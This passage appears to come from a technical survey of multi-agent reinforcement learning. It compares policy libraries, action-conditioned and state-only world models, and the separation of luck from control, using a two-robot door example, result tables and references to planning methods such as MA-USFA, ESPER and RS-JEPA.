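A simple remedy is for the whole team to switch to the same library policy at once. The teammates then behave as the stored values assume, so the team never does worse than the best policy in the library. But the team can choose among only $K$ joint policies, and there may be none that suits a task with different goals for different agents. Letting each agent choose separately allows $K^n$ combinations, but this is safe only under stricter conditions, for example if no agent's actions affect another's movements and the rewards add up.

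MA-USFA is designed to keep the $K^n$ combinations without the false assumptions. Its lower layer estimates each agent's successor features, also taking the teammates' reward weights as input. An upper layer, the composer, uses the state of the whole team to select a library policy for each agent. The composer starts from the agents' separate choices and learns corrections across many tasks, so it needs no retraining for a new task.

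In the main test, agents on a five-by-five grid compete for the same valuable cells. When two of them head for the same cell, they collide with a set probability, and blocked agents receive a penalty. The table gives team rewards over 40 steps.

| Agents | Collision probability | Same policy for all | Separate choices | MA-USFA | Retrained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 31.5 | 38.8 | 38.4 | 37.6 |
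| 2 | 1 | 31.2 | 7.1 | 31.2 | 30.3 |
| 5 | 0 | 50.4 | 97.5 | 96.7 | 97.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 47.3 | −37.0 | 66.3 | 66.1 |

Performance collapses when agents choose separately partly because the successor features leave out the collision penalty, and not only because assumptions about teammates are outdated. The same omission can make the supposedly safe rule of switching together fail. When Zhao and Li added a policy that sends both agents to the contested area, this rule selected it and scored 7.1, although the library still contained a policy worth 31.2.

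MA-USFA has no comparable guarantee. In other runs with two agents and a 50 per cent chance of collision, it scored 28.3, compared with 31.3 for switching together. It also beat both fixed rules in a simulation of 196 traffic signals in Manhattan. The central planner was run with only two or three agents, on the grounds that larger joint action spaces could not be enumerated, although four agents with five actions each have only 625 joint actions.

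### Planning over sequences of policies

Generalized policy improvement assumes the agent will follow one library policy after its next action. Farebrother and colleagues instead plan with several policies in succession. They use a *jumpy world model*, a geometric horizon model that takes the policy and the discount factor as inputs and predicts distant states in one call.

In a plan such as "follow policy 1, then policy 2", the agent switches at each step with probability $\alpha$. It continues with policy 1 for another step only if it neither stops nor switches, so that stage has an effective discount factor of $\beta = \gamma(1-\alpha)$. With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.98, each policy accounts for half of the total weight. To value the plan, the model samples a state $x_1$ that policy 1 might reach, and then a state $x_2$ that policy 2 might reach from there. The estimate is

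$$\hat{Q} = 100 \times \left(0.5\,r(x_1) + 0.5\,r(x_2)\right)$$

The estimate of the plan's value is correct on average if the model is accurate. The plan lasts 100 steps on average, but estimating its value takes two samples instead of a 100-step rollout.

The library contained policies for reaching any given state, so a plan was a sequence of subgoals. The planner drew 256 candidate sequences in mazes and 1,024 in tasks where a robot arm moves cubes. It scored each sequence, started carrying out the best one and replanned later. On the long-horizon tasks, its success rate was about three times that of planning over single actions with a one-step model, and 89 per cent higher than selecting a single policy.

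Planning raised the success rate at moving three cubes from 9 to 92 per cent for policies that imitate the recorded behaviour. But in the largest maze, three of the five kinds of policy never succeeded alone, and planning with them succeeded at most 3 per cent of the time, because a planner can only combine skills that the policies have.

These experiments, like those of Chung and colleagues, involve a single agent, so they do not show that the approach works for teams. If each of ten agents has four policies, there are 4¹⁰ ≈ 1.05 million policy combinations for one stage and 1.1 × 10¹² for two. Both numbers are far smaller than the roughly 10³⁴⁹ sequences of joint actions over 50 steps with five actions per agent, but $K^n$ still grows exponentially with the size of the team.

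If agents could switch policies at different times, each could be in either stage of a two-stage plan, so there would also be up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of stages. Choosing one agent's policy at a time would take 40 evaluations per stage. The model would still need every agent's policy as input, because otherwise its predictions would be based on the same outdated assumptions about teammates as in the counterexample.

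## What is lost when the prediction leaves out actions

Suppose two robots stand at a closed door, and at every step each robot pushes it with probability 0.1, independently of the other. In world A, the door opens only if both push at the same time. In world B, pushing has no effect, but a faulty latch lets the door swing open with probability 0.01. A state-only model that predicts whether the door will open gives the same answer in both worlds, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent in A and 1 per cent in B. An action-conditioned model gives different answers:

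| Joint action | Door opens in world A | Door opens in world B |
|---|---|---|
| Both push | 100% | 1% |
| One pushes | 0% | 1% |
| Neither pushes | 0% | 1% |

The team controls the door in world A and has no influence on it in world B. More recordings of the door would not help the state-only model tell the worlds apart, because they look the same in both. The example shows why *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* calls for predictions under intervention.

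A fuller description of the state would contain traces of the actions. If it includes the robots' positions, every open door in world A has two robots beside it. But robots in world B might gather at the door after it opens to go through, so the same pattern can appear without the robots controlling the door.

### Luck and control

Suppose an open door is worth 10 to the team, and a landmark that the robots can always reach is worth 3. A planner that picks the most valuable of its predicted states, as MAGI does, will choose the open door in both worlds once that state is among the samples. In world A this is a good choice if the robots can learn to push together. In world B the team gets an average of 0.1 instead of 3.

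Researchers have studied this mistake most closely in *return-conditioned policies*. These learn by imitation to predict the recorded action from the state and the total reward earned in the rest of the episode. A user then asks for a high reward to get good behaviour. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game in which one action always gives a reward of 1, while another sometimes gives 1 but loses 2.5 on average. Of the recorded games that earned 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third used the gamble. A policy that imitates those games earns −0.17 on average, however many games it learns from, because those games exclude the gambles that lost.

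Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved in 2022 that such policies are optimal only under strict conditions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists these conditions as nearly deterministic dynamics, data that cover expert behaviour, and a unique best action for each return.

Paster and colleagues prove which outcomes a policy of this kind can reliably reach. An outcome $z$ qualifies exactly when

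$$p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, z)$$

The condition requires that, once the actions are known, learning that the outcome occurred does not change the probabilities of the states along the way. In world A, a joint push always opens the door, so learning that it opened does not change the probability. The condition holds, and robots that imitate the recorded openings will both push. In world B, the door's chance of opening is 1 per cent given the actions, but 100 per cent given that it opened, so the condition fails. Robots that imitate the recorded openings in this world push a tenth of the time, and the door opens 1 per cent of the time. MAGI uses final states as its goals, and Paster and colleagues expect final states to be among the outcomes that often depend on luck.

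The proposed remedy, ESPER, learns to sort recorded trajectories into clusters that don't help predict how the environment will respond. It then labels each trajectory with its cluster's average reward, which averages out good and bad luck. On a scale where the best possible average is 1, ESPER scored 1.0 on the gambling game, 0.99 at Connect Four against a randomized opponent and 0.81 on the puzzle 2048, compared with −0.02, 0.80 and 0.57 for ordinary return conditioning. Each result comes from three training runs.

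A hidden variable like the one in MAGI's autoencoder does not solve the problem by itself. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, point out that the usual Kullback–Leibler penalty limits how much the variable reveals about the future, but does not distinguish what the agent controls from what it doesn't. MAGI trains with a penalty of this type, so one value of its hidden variable could stand for a lucky opening just as well as for a joint push. Yang and colleagues instead require that the variable $z$ carry no information about the next state or reward beyond what the history and the current action already give:

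$$\mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1}; z \mid \text{history}, s_t, a_t) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{MI}(r_t; z \mid \text{history}, s_t, a_t) = 0$$

Here MI is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity gives no information about the other. Under this rule, $z$ can represent "both robots push" but not "the latch slips". Yang and colleagues prove that the reward predicted for each $z$ equals the reward the policy will earn if the constraint holds exactly, the data match the environment, and learning introduces no errors.

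One test used two slot machines, one of which paid out 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. The recorded player used the better machine in only a tenth of the games, so each machine accounted for half of the recorded wins. Copying the choices made in the winning games therefore wins only 50 per cent of the time. The proposed method came close to the best possible result. On a slippery grid, it did no better than the alternatives when the data came from nearly expert play, but it did clearly better when the data were poor.

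Both remedies put the actions back into training, and for a team these must be joint actions. If robot 1's model takes only robot 1's push as input, the teammate's push counts as luck, and the door in world A seems to open 10 per cent of the time when robot 1 pushes. ESPER treats the opponent's moves in Connect Four as luck, which is reasonable because the player cannot arrange them in advance the way a team can arrange its members' moves.

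### Predictions that go out of date

Suppose the robots in world A learn to push half of the time. The door now opens in 25 per cent of steps, but a state-only model trained on the old recordings still predicts 1 per cent. If 10 per cent of its training data come from the new policies, it predicts 3.4 per cent. An action-conditioned model does not need to change, because a joint push still opens the door. Averaging its predictions over the new policies gives the correct 25 per cent, as long as the model is accurate in the states that the improved team visits.

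One obvious response is to keep retraining, as Wang and colleagues did with MAGI, whose goals improved along with its agents. Better evidence that retraining works comes from RS-JEPA, a single-robot planner. In *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning*, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) give its upper level a "self-model", which predicts where the lower-level planner will actually end up when given a particular subgoal. That outcome changes whenever the lower level improves, so they retrain the self-model on executed attempts in five rounds of about 2,000 episodes. They give older attempts less weight because these understate what the planner can now do.

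On LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated multi-stage manipulation tasks, the farthest goal that the robot reached half the time moved from 27 to 179 control steps away. The final success rate was 50.7 per cent when the upper level predicted the state its own planner would reach. With the same search and practice budget, the rate was 27.4 per cent when the upper level predicted how the world would evolve instead.

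Dependence on the current policy can be useful, because a planner must account for what its own agents can do. In another test, He and colleagues halved a real robot arm's action limit and gave every method two rounds of practice. The environment's dynamics did not change, so a model of the dynamics alone could not show that distant subgoals were now out of reach. RS-JEPA then inserted a peg in 11 of 20 trials, while no other planner succeeded in more than 5.

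The self-model takes a subgoal as input, so it is more informative than a state-only prediction. Without listing joint actions, it could predict what happens if the team tries to open the door. But that prediction covers only what the team can do now. The model by He and colleagues predicts the median outcome, which is a closed door in world B and also in world A until the robots have learned to push together.

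### Coordinated outcomes are rare

If $n$ robots must all push and each does so independently with probability 0.1, the door opens with probability $0.1^n$. The table shows how hard it is to find an open door by sampling from a perfect state-only model.

| Robots that must push | Rate of opening | Chance of an open door in 100 samples | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 63% | 299 |
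| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | about 3,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | about 300,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.000001% | about 3 × 10¹⁰ |

Training has the same difficulty. A million recorded steps would contain about ten openings of a door that needs five robots and almost certainly none of a door that needs ten, so a model trained on them would never learn that the ten-robot door can open. State-only prediction avoids an exponential search over joint actions, but the number of steps needed to record an opening still grows exponentially with the number of robots.

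With an accurate action-conditioned model, a planner would need to check only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of pushing and not pushing. A learned model can help only if it correctly predicts the effect of a joint push without any examples of one. That is plausible if each push moves the door a little, because the effects add up. But if the door stays shut until the tenth robot pushes, the recordings contain no evidence of what ten pushes would do.

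Sampling outside the usual range, as MAGI does with its uniform draws between −$D$ and $D$ standard deviations, helps somewhat. Suppose the two-robot door opens when one hidden variable is in the top 1 per cent of a normal distribution, above 2.33. With $D$ = 3, uniform draws reach that region 11 per cent of the time, but with $D$ = 2 they never do. If ten robots each push when their own variable is in its top 10 per cent, uniform sampling with $D$ = 3 raises the chance of a joint push from one in 10 billion to about one in 270,000, but the chance still shrinks exponentially with team size. The benefit also depends on the decoder having learned to decode such extreme values correctly.

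A stronger reply is that policies determine how rare a state is, and policies that take a goal as input can change this. If ten robots respond to the goal "door open" by each pushing with probability 0.9, the door opens 35 per cent of the time, and every success supplies new training data. Some methods deliberately look for unusual states. CMAE, for example, sets the team goals chosen from states it has rarely visited.

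Nimonkar and colleagues observed how far a team can get before its first win in a StarCraft battle with five units. The agents at first ran from the enemy to the edge of the map and died there, then learned to stand still and shoot. By two million steps they had tried several strategies without winning, and by four million they were concentrating their fire and retreating between shots. Agents trained with IPPO and rewarded only for wins still behaved more or less at random.

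This is good evidence that a team can work towards an outcome it has never reached. However, each critic took its agent's own action as input, so the method does not use states alone. A battle also has many intermediate outcomes, since a team can lose with more or fewer enemies still alive. The ten-robot door has no intermediate outcomes, because it stays fully closed even when nine robots push.

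### Counting states and counting actions

Like the joint action space, the joint state space grows exponentially with the number of agents, and it is often larger. Ten robots on a grid of 25 cells have about 9.5 × 10¹³ joint states but only 9.8 million joint actions. By this count, leaving actions out of one-step predictions gains nothing, because a robot that can stay put or move in four directions has five actions and can reach at most five cells.

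The advantage of predicting states rather than actions grows with the horizon, because many action sequences lead to the same place. Over four steps, a robot on an open grid has 5⁴ = 625 action sequences but can reach at most 41 cells. Ten robots have about 9 × 10²⁷ joint sequences over the same four steps, but at most about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ joint positions. Over twenty steps, one robot has about 9.5 × 10¹³ sequences and can reach at most 841 cells.

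Both counts still grow exponentially with the number of robots, so a state predictor needs further structure, such as interchangeable robots or robots that move independently in different rooms. If the recordings come from competent teams, most possible states never occur, so the model can concentrate on a few common patterns. These regularities often make future states easier to model than the value of every joint action. They help least when the state is complicated and the choices are few, as when two robots with cameras, wheels and arms only have to decide whether to push.

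### Who should push

A goal such as "door open" does not specify which robot should do what. Suppose two of three robots must push the door while the third holds down a switch. If each robot independently goes to the door with probability 2/3, two will go on average, but exactly two will go only 44 per cent of the time.

MAGI's bonus gives each robot its own place in the goal state, which settles where each robot goes but not what it does once it gets there. Two robots standing correctly at the door may still fail to push at the same moment. If each pushes once during the next four steps and picks the step at random, they push together a quarter of the time. The same missing information makes it hard to recover actions from planned states when several joint actions would fit.

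Policies can learn a division of labour from experience, even with a single shared goal. In Nimonkar and colleagues' StarCraft battles, agents sharing one network came to specialize by unit type, with stalkers attacking from a distance and zealots closing in. But a zealot's observation includes the fact that it is a zealot. Nothing distinguishes identical robots with the same view of the door unless a designer gives them identities or they communicate.

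Even if each agent's subgoal also covers the objects that agent should affect, the subgoals do not specify when the agents should act. A planner needs to predict the results of joint actions to check that a particular set of simultaneous actions will work.

### When search finds the model's errors

Action-conditioned planning has its own weakness, because searching for the best predicted result tends to find the model's mistakes. Suppose ten robots are in world B, where pushing is useless, and a table records one trial of each of the 1,024 push patterns. The door will have opened by luck in about ten of those trials. A planner that relies on the table will choose one of those ten patterns and predict certain success, when the real chance is 1 per cent. With too little data, a model that takes actions as input also fails to separate luck from control.

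The more candidates a planner compares, the more it can overestimate the best one. As He and colleagues note, if predictions have random errors of size $\sigma$, the best of $N$ candidates can look better than it is by up to $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. A team of $n$ robots with $d$ actions each has $N = d^n$ joint actions, so the bound becomes $\sigma\sqrt{2n\ln d}$ and grows only with the square root of the team's size. With five actions each, the bound is 3.1$\sigma$ for three robots and 5.7$\sigma$ for ten. The formula assumes that errors are equally large everywhere, but real models usually do worse on joint actions far from their data.

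*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition of the problem. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ in the real environment and $J_{\hat{T}}(\pi)$ its value under the learned model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies such that

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat{T}}(\pi') > J_{\hat{T}}(\pi)$$

so that planning in the model would favour the worse one. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable over large sets of policies. Leaving aside trivial cases, the only exception is a model that ranks all the policies exactly as the environment does. The theorem doesn't say how much reward the wrong choice costs, which may be very little. The paper also defines a weaker form of exploitation and derives a planning horizon within which a model is safe from it.

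The loss can be large in practice. When He and colleagues trained the self-model on outcomes predicted by the world model instead of executed ones, success on LIBERO-Long fell from 50.7 to 31.3 per cent. The robot's reach grew at first, then shrank as errors accumulated from round to round. Executed attempts correct such errors because the search keeps choosing subgoals for which the model's predictions are too optimistic, and execution then shows that the robot can't reach them.

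A planner that chooses among predicted states can also go wrong when its goal critic overestimates the value of a candidate. But it usually compares far fewer candidates, and it draws them from a model trained on futures that have occurred.

A planner's score does not show whether its failures come from the model or the search. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) defines model error as the lowest failure rate any planner can achieve with the same model, cost function and amount of computation. The rest of a planner's failure rate is search error. Suppose one planner fails in 60 per cent of trials and another, using the same model, fails in 35 per cent. At least 25 percentage points of the first planner's failure rate are due to search, and at most 35 to the model. Without such a test, it is unclear whether model predictive control did worse than MAGI because of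 its predictions or because it searched too few joint actions.

### Checking a goal before pursuing it

A planner can combine the two kinds of prediction by having a state-only model propose a goal and then testing whether the agents can reach it. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) shows why even a single agent needs such a test. In its grid game, the agent must collect a sword and a shield, neither of which it can put down, before it fights a monster. About 3 per cent of the states that one planner generated could never occur. Another 5 per cent were possible states that the agent could no longer reach, such as one without the sword after it had picked the sword up. At these error rates, a planner that compares 20 candidates has an 81 per cent chance of including at least one unreachable state, and that state's estimated value may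 be high.

The remedy is a separate network that predicts how many steps the current policy will need to reach a target. Each real step adds one to the estimate, reaching the target sets it to zero, and an episode that ends elsewhere counts as infinitely long. Half of the training targets come from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes and a quarter from the generator, so that the network also learns about impossible states. In experiments with 20 training runs, Zhao and colleagues found that rejecting unreachable targets reduced the number of plans built on them and improved performance on new tasks. For the door in world B, a planner should use the predicted probability of success, not just whether success is possible, because even a 1 per cent chance counts as possible.

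Another way to test a goal is to search for actions that lead to it, as FF-JEPA does with the subgoals it proposes. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) uses a single network that predicts a series of subgoals between the present and the finished task when given an instruction, and the next state when given an action. The planner simulates ten steps and scores each action sequence by how close it ever gets to each subgoal, with more weight on the early subgoals. It predicts the subgoals again at every planning step. On long routes around hazards, its success rate was more than double that of a policy that imitated the same demonstrations.

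For the two robots at the door, such a check would take four predictions, one for each combination of pushing and not pushing. In world A, an accurate model predicts that a joint push opens the door. In world B, it predicts a 1 per cent chance of the door opening for every combination, so the planner can choose the landmark instead. Because the check looks only a few steps ahead, the search also has less opportunity to exploit errors that build up over a long rollout.

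These hybrids have so far controlled single agents, and a planner for a team would have to check joint actions. Testing one robot's action at a time would miss the solution in world A, because neither robot can open the door by changing only its own action. But the planner can use the proposed goal to identify which robots need to act together. If the goal places two of ten robots at the door and the rest in other rooms, the planner can test the 25 joint actions of those two and let the other eight follow their policies.
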